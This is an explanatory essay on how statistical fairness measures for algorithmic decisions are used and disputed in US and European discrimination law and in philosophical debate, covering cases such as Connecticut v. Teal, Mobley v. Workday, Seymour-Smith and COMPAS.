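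Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, developed this approach for organisations that have to combine their own records with public data. In their 25,000 simulations, the true figure was always within the bounds, even though the two sources didn't quite match in most of them. They also suggest using the average of all the possible values as a single estimate. Its errors averaged close to zero across the simulations, but their standard deviation was about 15 percentage points, so the estimate could be badly wrong for any one bank. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation needed grows exponentially as more are added.

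## Which measures do courts and regulators ask for?

American employment cases usually start with a raw gap between groups. The parties turn to conditional comparisons when the employer defends the practice behind the gap, or when they disagree about whom to count. European judges also start by comparing groups, but they have avoided fixed thresholds. Neither legal system has a list of the factors an analyst may hold fixed.

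### Three steps in an American case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into it in the Duke Power case, and Congress wrote the procedure into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion discussed below, summarises the three steps. The last column here adds the measure that suits each one:

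| Step | Who must prove it | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Worker | Selection rates by group, with a significance test |
| The practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" | Employer | How well the practice predicts job performance |
| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Worker | Selection rates and job performance under both practices |

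Suppose 60% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants pass a hiring test, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Even if the employer shows that people with higher scores do better work, the rejected applicants can win their case if the employer refuses to use another test that predicts performance just as well and has an impact ratio of 0.85.

Error-rate parity and predictive parity are not a standard part of these steps. The closest equivalent is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower but does the job no worse. Checking for this amounts to comparing the groups' scores with job performance held fixed.

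The choice of whom to compare can also introduce conditioning at the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the better jobs mostly to White people. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and said that the people in the better jobs should be compared with those qualified and available for them, which in effect holds qualifications fixed. That is reasonable unless the workers are challenging the qualification itself, as they were at Duke Power.

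The leading case on regressions is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that a regression can be evidence of discrimination even if it omits some measurable factors, as long as it accounts for the major ones. Omitting a factor normally weakens the evidence but doesn't make it inadmissible. The Court did not say how to identify the major factors, or what to do about a factor that discrimination has already affected. Expert witnesses argue about both questions in each case.

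### The four-fifths rule, job by job

Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. The Guidelines are not binding law. The EEOC (2026), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding Title VII rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

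Employers are supposed to make the calculation separately for each job. They first check the whole selection process, and if it shows adverse impact, they check each component. If the whole process passes, the agencies usually don't ask about the components.

The Supreme Court took a stricter view of components in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state of Connecticut used a written test as the first stage in choosing supervisors:

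| | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

(The ratios here divide the Black candidates' rate by the White candidates' rate.)

Black candidates did better in the final promotion figures, but the Court ruled five to four that the employer could not use those figures to defend the test, because Title VII protects each person, including those the test had eliminated. The same reasoning applies to software that screens out applicants before a human sees them. An employer can't defend the software just by showing that the group it eventually hired was balanced.

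A worker must also identify the particular practice that caused the gap, which is difficult when a model has hundreds of inputs. The 1991 law lets a worker challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated. A worker suing over a complex model would probably rely on this exception or argue that the model is a single practice.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women. Employers must publish a summary of the audit.

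If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. This measure can hide a gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

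The audit is otherwise unconditional, because it holds neither qualifications nor job performance fixed. It has no pass mark, so an employer that publishes the result can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although it could still face a discrimination claim. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and must report how many people they could not classify. The city's guidance does not let auditors infer race from names and addresses.

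Employers that use the same tool can also share an audit based on their combined data. In the 2026 study of a hiring vendor, Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.90 in the pooled data, but 82 individual positions showed adverse impact. An audit under Local Law 144 could report the pooled ratio and miss the adverse impact in individual positions, which the job-by-job approach of the Uniform Guidelines is designed to detect.

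### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. On June 9, 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional.

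The Office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears being sued over a gap will be tempted to make decisions by race. It added that the government may not push employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise. The Office's main example is New Haven, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city, which had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office argued that employers still face pressure to overreact, even if the ruling shows that the law already restrains those who do.

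It did not call for abandoning disparate impact altogether. Instead, it proposed to treat a gap as a clue to intentional discrimination and to make each step harder for workers:

| Step | The Office's reading |
|---|---|
| Disparity | The practice itself must have caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose |
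| Alternative | It must work equally well, including on cost, and a reasonable dispute about this favours the employer |

The second change would matter most for hiring software. A developer who trains a model on a company's successful employees can nearly always show that the model is somewhat helpful in predicting who will succeed. The old Guidelines are more demanding. An employer that validates a test by correlating scores with performance must document 34 items marked essential, including how it measured good work. The Office's own standard would excuse almost any model, though it has a point that the old requirements are a heavy burden for an ordinary company.

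It also lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes are job-related, so Duke Power's diploma rule would get that presumption. The Office reconciles its view with Griggs v. Duke Power by pointing to signs of intent, such as the company's segregated jobs and the new test it introduced on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the consequences of the company's requirements, not its motives.

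The first change could renew the dispute over which variables to control for. If unequal schooling counts as an outside factor, an analyst should hold diplomas fixed, and the gap at Duke Power disappears. If the diploma rule counts as the cause because it turned unequal schooling into unequal promotion, the gap remains. The Office did not explain how to decide which of these applies.

The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) counters that disparate-impact law has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law is especially useful against AI tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. There may be no discriminatory intent in such cases, so a doctrine limited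 to cases where intent is likely would miss much of the harm that worries Burrows.

### What the opinion changed by the end of 2026

The Office's opinion is not a court ruling. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that the opinion left Title VII unchanged and that workers can still sue. Lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow it. *The Death of Disparate Impact* (Epstein Becker Green) says it binds only the EEOC, while *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) says it binds every federal agency.

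Agencies have acted on it anyway. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC's proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's guidance but leave the statute's three steps in place.

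The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop collecting employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice a gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools. Stopping would be risky, because a worker's lawyer can still calculate the same ratios. Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* similarly warns employers that less federal scrutiny does not eliminate their legal risk.

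California regulations in force since October 2025 allow an employer's bias testing, or its failure to do any, as evidence in a discrimination case. They don't specify which measure to use. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software concerns Workday, whose programs many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected every time. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because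 they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday objected that these applicants had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs. Lin held that they still shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants. These rulings did not establish that the software discriminates.

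If the case reaches a trial on the statistics, the choice between pooled and separate figures could decide it, since older people may apply for more competitive jobs, much as women at Berkeley applied to more competitive departments. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would matter little to the age claim, because it expressly did not address age discrimination. A defence specific to age cases also lets an employer rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

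### Magnet schools in Maryland

A school admissions case now before the Supreme Court shows that a ruling can depend on which comparison a court uses. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, over four selective middle schools. The parents say the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants.

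Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American, and they get 60 of 100 places under an old policy but 45 under a new one. Their admission rate under the new policy is still higher than other students' (11.3% against 9.2%), so a raw comparison of applicants shows no disadvantage, although a comparison with the old policy shows a loss of 15 places.

Another comparison holds test scores fixed. The district now admits students by lottery, and students at affluent schools need a higher score to enter. Asian American students are concentrated in those schools, so they may have a lower chance of admission than other students with the same score, even if their overall admission rate is higher.

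The U.S. Supreme Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy is intentionally discriminatory. The claim is constitutional, not a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could also affect employment law.

### The European Court's preferred comparison

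In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The Court said that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, so 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women did not.

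Looking at both outcomes matters because the gap can seem small in one and large in the other. Women were 89% as likely as men to have protection, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but 38% more likely to lack it. The Court did not think the 1985 figures alone showed a large enough gap. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap was considerable but that the government had justified the rule.

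In a 2024 case, the Court held that it was enough for a rule to disadvantage a significantly higher proportion of women than men, even if the workers who benefited were not mainly men. KfH, a German dialysis provider, paid its part-time staff an overtime supplement only when they exceeded full-time hours. About 85% of its part-time workers were women, but so were about 68% of its full-time workers.

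Once a claimant has shown a particular disadvantage, the other side must justify the rule. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain that this includes showing that no less harmful means would achieve the rule's aim. For example, an employer who requires a certain level of education would need to show that the job can't be done well without it. This is much stricter than the American Office's "helpful" standard, and it requires the employer, not the worker, to address alternatives.

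### The case for conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues call the European approach "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large, depending on the harm, the people affected and the country's history. Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength, and conclude that nobody can reduce European discrimination law to an automated test.

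They also think it works badly for algorithms unless judges get more consistent evidence. Claimants have often relied on intuition, since anyone can see that a height requirement will exclude more women than men. But if an algorithm never shows someone a job advert, that person may not know the job existed. Without standard evidence, companies can also choose whichever fairness measure makes their system look best.

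Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a baseline measure. It compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of those who benefit. At the German dialysis company, with no conditioning variable, women would make up 85% of those who lose out and 68% of those who benefit. The measure takes account of both outcomes, as the Court did in *Seymour-Smith*. It has no threshold, so judges would still decide whether a gap is unlawful.

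The Court, however, compared rates within each sex, while conditional demographic disparity compares the make-up of the people who received the favourable outcome with that of the people who did not. The two measures always agree on which group is worse off, but conditional demographic disparity gives a lower figure when that group is a small minority, even if the rates that the Court would compare are the same.

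A more serious objection is that conditioning can relieve the employer of its burden of proof. If a claimant challenges a diploma requirement and the court accepts figures that hold diplomas fixed, the gap may vanish at the first stage, and the employer would never have to justify the requirement. To avoid this, a court could start with the raw gap and condition on a variable only after the employer has defended it. Wachter and colleagues' proposal would make the calculation consistent, but judges would still have to decide which variables to hold fixed.

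Splitting people into more strata can also make a real gap look like chance. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 1,000 men and 44% of 1,000 women. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the employer divides the applicants into ten equal strata with the same rates, the gap in each is only about 0.85 times its standard error, and no stratum shows a significant difference. Averaging the gaps over the strata, as Wachter and colleagues recommend for reporting, gives a gap that is again about 2.7 times its standard error.

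### Which people are comparable?

The Court of Justice ruled on a conditioning variable in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at under two metres elsewhere. Everyone in the district was treated the same, so comparing only people within it would have shown no difference in treatment. The Court held that all the company's urban customers were in a comparable situation, wherever they lived. A similar approach to redlining would stop a lender from hiding a gap between groups by controlling for neighbourhood.

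DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Students counted as riskier if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. The organisation Algorithm Audit tested how representative the selected students were by comparing their backgrounds with those of all the students DUO had applied the profile to. Students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented, and the Dutch government apologised in 2024.

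The profile used only age, type of education and distance, so holding all three fixed would have removed any gap in the risk scores. The unconditional comparison was therefore the right place to start, but it could not show whether the three criteria predicted misuse well enough to justify the gap. Establishing that would require checks on a random sample of students.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which measure to use or which controls are permitted. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

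## Why do people still disagree about which measure to use?

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of measure open, and researchers haven't agreed on one either. People can accept the same figures about COMPAS or mortgage lending and still disagree about whether the system is fair. They differ over whether recorded differences between groups reflect real ones, who should bear the burden of past injustice, and whether a measure is evidence of unfairness or a target to meet. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) call the question of what morally justifies enforcing a particular measure "crucial but often neglected".

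### Equal selection rates

People who favour equal selection rates distrust the records that other measures rely on. Wachter and colleagues call a measure "bias-preserving" if a model that predicted every recorded outcome perfectly would always pass it. In the earlier lending example, the two groups repay at rates of 50% and 20% because employers discriminated against the second. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, so it would satisfy both error-rate parity and predictive parity, even though the employers' discrimination would now also reduce the second group's access to loans. Comparing selection rates would show the gap, because the model would approve 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Wachter and colleagues think bias-preserving measures fit poorly with European law's aim of reducing real inequality.

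In 2016 the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian traced disagreements over which measure to use to assumptions about data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher describes these as assumptions about how what we observe relates to the underlying features. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that test scores or credit records measure people's abilities roughly correctly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in ability, so a gap in the records must come from bias. Equal selection rates follow naturally from the second assumption, but under the first they force the decision-maker to make mistakes.

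The usual objection to requiring equal selection rates is that even an algorithm that predicted every outcome correctly would fail the test whenever base rates differ. This is a good objection if the recorded difference is real, even if its causes are unjust. In lending, equal approval rates would then leave many more people with bad debts in the group that repays less often. The case for equal selection rates is stronger for a training course that teaches the missing skill than for a loan that harms people who can't repay it.

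Equal selection rates also don't guarantee that a decision-maker assesses each group with equal care. Fleisher imagines a college that predicts accurately which White applicants will graduate but picks Black applicants at random. If half of each group would graduate and the college admits half of each, nearly all the White students it admits will graduate, but only about half of the Black students will. The college will also have turned away many of the Black applicants who would have graduated.

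A similar dispute has come up over text that AI models write. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to create an American chief executive 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. The right share might be 33.0%, women's share of actual chief executives, or 49.8%, their share of the whole population. Zheng and colleagues argue that job statistics partly reflect past barriers and discrimination, so even accurate statistics can't by themselves show what the share ought to be. An employer who judges its hiring against the current workforce relies on the same kind of statistic.

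### Equal rates among the similarly qualified

Žliobaitė argues for conditional measures on the grounds that a raw comparison treats everyone as equally deserving. This argument depends on the view that an employer should be held responsible for how it treats applicants, but not for the schools they went to. Suppose a firm hires half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women who apply for engineering jobs. On this view, a woman who is unqualified because her school never taught her physics has a serious complaint against the school, but not against the firm.

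Critics reply that the firm still leaves her to bear the consequences of what the school did. They also point out that employers choose the qualifications, and some, like the diploma at Duke Power, have little to do with the job. A defender can answer the second point by requiring the employer to justify each qualification before anyone holds it fixed. That seems right, but it moves the argument from statistics to the value of the qualification, and it doesn't answer the first point.

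### Error-rate parity

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. If a high score means the same thing for Black and White defendants, a judge knows what to believe about a defendant with that score. But fairness usually concerns how we treat people, and Hellman thinks the score's mistakes matter more for that question.

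Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, so the mistakes tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on White defendants. Hellman sees unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but doesn't claim that they are unfair in themselves.

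Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate, which may require using race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for White defendants but not for Black defendants. A model given each defendant's race can count unstable housing only for White defendants. Hellman argues that American law allows this use of race more often than developers think.

The best reply is that a court can produce unequal ratios while treating equally risky people alike. The court in the earlier example labels everyone with a 60% chance of a new arrest higher risk, and nobody with a 20% chance. Its ratios for the two groups are 1.3 and 0.2, even though it weighs mistakes the same way for both. Hellman could answer that the difference in risk may itself come from injustice, which is one of the things the ratio is supposed to help detect, but then we learn little about the court from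 the ratio.

How much an error matters also depends on what is done to the person as a result. Fleisher describes an example by the philosopher Clinton Castro, in which a city gives vouchers for free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men are more often violent, so men who would have stayed peaceful are more likely to get a voucher than peaceful women are. The false positive rate is therefore higher for men, but hardly anyone would call the programme unfair to them.

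### One threshold for everyone

Sharad Goel, one of the researchers behind risk-adjusted regression, rejects parity measures as goals. In a talk summary published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, he argued that it is often better to "treat similarly risky people similarly", using the most accurate risk estimates available. A court that equalised error rates by giving each group its own cut-off would break this rule.

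The estimates have to be accurate as well as calibrated. In an example that Fleisher takes from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, a bank scores people only by postcode. Black and White applicants in the same postcode default equally often, so the score is calibrated. But the bank has deliberately ignored everything else, so it turns away reliable borrowers in poor, mostly Black postcodes. It would identify many of those borrowers if it made the best estimates it could.

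Goel, Sam Corbett-Davies and their colleagues develop the case against parity measures in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In their example of college admissions, satisfying several popular definitions of fairness produces a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have had. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their grades. The researchers recommend designing the policy around the outcomes people want. If a college values diversity, that policy may not use a single threshold. Goel concedes in a summary that the approach is "not universally applicable".

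Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximising profit. A lender that approves everyone above its break-even point passes a one-threshold test, even if its refusals leave a poor group poorer. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare. Kasy and Goel both want to judge policies by their consequences, but they disagree about whether maximising the decision-maker's own objective is a sensible place to start.

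Other critics reject the idea that equal scores must mean equal risks. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't hold ordinary hiring to this standard, and that algorithms are no different. Lippert-Rasmussen would therefore leave open adjusting an algorithm's results to reduce differences in false positive rates.

### Hedden's coins

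The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general argument against parity measures in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). To find out which measures a fair algorithm must satisfy, Hedden describes an obviously fair algorithm and checks which ones it fails.

Each person gets a coin at random, and each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no method could predict better.

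Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, so each room of 20 people gets 10 heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
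| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of those two rates | 3 | 1 |
| Correct among predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| All mistakes | 20% | 40% |
| Average score, actual heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, actual tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Predicted heads per actual head | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Every row except the first differs between the rooms, so the algorithm fails ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers. It passes only calibration, because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. A fair algorithm can't violate a necessary condition of fairness, so none of the ten is necessary. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the failures. The gaps are another example of infra-marginality, because most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5 and are easy to predict, while those in room B have a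 chance close to 0.5.

Hedden limits the conclusion to whether predictions are unfair to people because of their group, and leaves open whether the decisions based on them are just. Hedden also admits that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect how the coins land.

The example is also limited because gaps this large require small rooms or a very unlikely draw. Random assignment would give two rooms of several thousand people nearly the same mix of coins. The argument still holds, because it needs only one counterexample. But an auditor who finds such gaps between large groups of real people should look for a cause.

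Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the label describes a person's own coin, while real models predict what someone will do from what other people did. A car insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, or it could charge more because other people of the same age crash often. Viganò and colleagues think the second practice is wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat the driver as an individual. Greater accuracy may be part of the justification, but fairness might also require the harm from mistakes to be proportionate across groups, and error-rate parity could make it so.

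Viganò and colleagues argue only that error-rate parity could be required, and they don't show that it is. Hertweck (2023), in a summary also called *People are not coins*, says that they dispute the coin argument's relevance to machine learning, not its correctness. Fleisher responds by changing the example so that each label comes from tossing other coins made in the same factory run. The predictions now depend on data about other coins, and the algorithm still seems fair. This doesn't fully answer Viganò and colleagues, who say that the distinction matters for people and not for coins. Coins from one run are assumed to be alike, whereas two drivers of the same age may have little else in common.

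Even calibration may not be necessary for fairness. Fleisher imagines a city that has to decide which homes to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap and lead poisons children, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for White homeowners, and the score isn't calibrated. But nobody has a reasonable complaint, because every house gets treated.

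A score that is calibrated by race can also be miscalibrated for smaller groups within each race. Suppose that 70% of Black defendants and 70% of White defendants with a certain score are arrested again. Among the Black defendants with that score, the rate could still be 80% for the young and 60% for the old. The same score would then mean a higher risk for a young Black man than for an older one. Only a perfect prediction would be calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

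### Who should bear the cost of past injustice?

Better data can settle some of these disputes. In the hospital study, medical records were enough to show that the program had the wrong target. But better data can't settle who should bear the burden when past discrimination has really lowered a group's repayment rate. If a lender uses the same threshold for everyone, the people harmed by that discrimination bear it. If it equalises selection rates, the lender and the borrowers who default bear it. A government could instead fund grants at taxpayers' expense.

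Hedden prefers to keep predictions accurate and repair the injustice through other policies, and compares this to a congestion charge. The charge reduces traffic but burdens poor drivers most. A city would do better to charge everyone and cut poor people's taxes than to exempt poor drivers. Similarly, a government could pair an accurate risk score with reparations or criminal justice reform.

This plan is weak because the tax cut may never come. Hedden accepts that reparations may be politically impossible and that a company selling risk scores can't change the tax system. In at least some such cases, Hedden sees good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. So Hedden's practical disagreement with people who want to adjust algorithms is smaller than the coin example suggests, and it depends largely on whether anyone else is likely to act.

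### Evidence or target?

Fleisher thinks both sides have misunderstood what the measures are for. On this view, unequal error rates can be strong evidence that a system is unfair, but they don't settle the question, because a fair system may have them and an unfair one may not. An auditor should first work out what results a fair system would produce in the circumstances, and then compare them with the actual results.

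Suppose a website gives people a credit score so they can judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for every user, so a failure of calibration is evidence that something is wrong. If repayment rates differ between groups, we would expect even a fair score to have unequal false positive rates, so they are not evidence of unfairness. Fleisher reaches the opposite judgement about COMPAS, on the grounds that detaining someone needlessly is so serious that the gap in false positive rates outweighs the reassurance from calibration.

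Hedden also allows that a failed measure can be evidence, but stresses that the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases in each group are clear or borderline. The two sides therefore disagree less about the principle than about COMPAS. Some measures are also poor evidence. According to *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the four-fifths rule will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do.

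Treating a measure as a target creates a different problem, because a developer can improve the figure without improving anything else. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS would have equal false positive rates for Black and White defendants if it labeled about 318 more White defendants with no new arrest as higher-risk. This would not help any of the 805 Black defendants it mistakenly labeled higher-risk. Fleisher discusses this kind of case and calls it "managing the news".

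A measure can improve while the group it should protect ends up worse off. Suppose police arrested another 1,640 Black people who posed little risk and would not be arrested again, and COMPAS correctly labelled all of them low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to about 23%, the same as for White defendants, because the denominator would include far more people. But 805 people would still be wrongly labelled high risk, and 1,640 others would have needless arrests on their records.

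Targets remain popular partly because developers can build them into a model's training as constraints and regulators can check them without much judgement. Fleisher doesn't rule out using targets. If biased training data have made a score mean different things for different groups, forcing it to be calibrated may fix the actual problem. The evidence view is generally easier to defend, but people who disagree about what a fair result would look like will also disagree about what the evidence shows.

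### What affected people choose

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, studied how people without AI expertise choose measures. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher, examining a model that rated German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They picked the characteristics on which they wanted the model to be fair, then a measure for each, then how much unfairness they would tolerate. The 26 participants in the main analysis made 128 choices of measure:

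| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Same result if only this characteristic changes | 31 |
| A measure the participant designed | 28 |
| Equal true positive rates | 20 |
| Equal selection rates among people alike in legitimate respects | 18 |
| Similar people get similar results | 18 |
| Error-rate parity | 10 |
| Equal selection rates | 0 |

Luo and colleagues call the most popular measure "counterfactual fairness", but participants saw a version that holds every other feature fixed, which is the twin test rather than Kusner and colleagues' definition. Participants who chose it often said that an irrelevant characteristic shouldn't affect the result. They may not have considered indirect discrimination, which the twin test misses.

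Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different characteristics. Error-rate parity was the most common choice for foreign workers, and the twin test was the most common for age. Many of the measures participants designed themselves combined two existing ones. Participants also cared about more than legally protected groups. Fifteen wanted the model to be fair to people whether or not they had a registered telephone, and one participant called telephone registration "nonsense" as a basis for judging credit.

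Participants also tolerated little disparity. For the most common pairings of a characteristic with an existing measure, their average tolerance was between 3% and 6%, well below the 20% that the four-fifths rule allows. But these figures are hard to compare across measures, and participants did not have to say what they would give up to meet them.

It is striking that nobody chose equal selection rates, but this is weak evidence about the public. Of the 30 people recruited, 29 had a university degree and most were under 30. Everyone considered the same credit decision, where the ability to repay is an obvious reason to treat people differently. Luo and colleagues also left out four people who cared only about which facts the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan. People choosing a measure for school places or police searches might decide differently, as might people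 who had lost out in such decisions.
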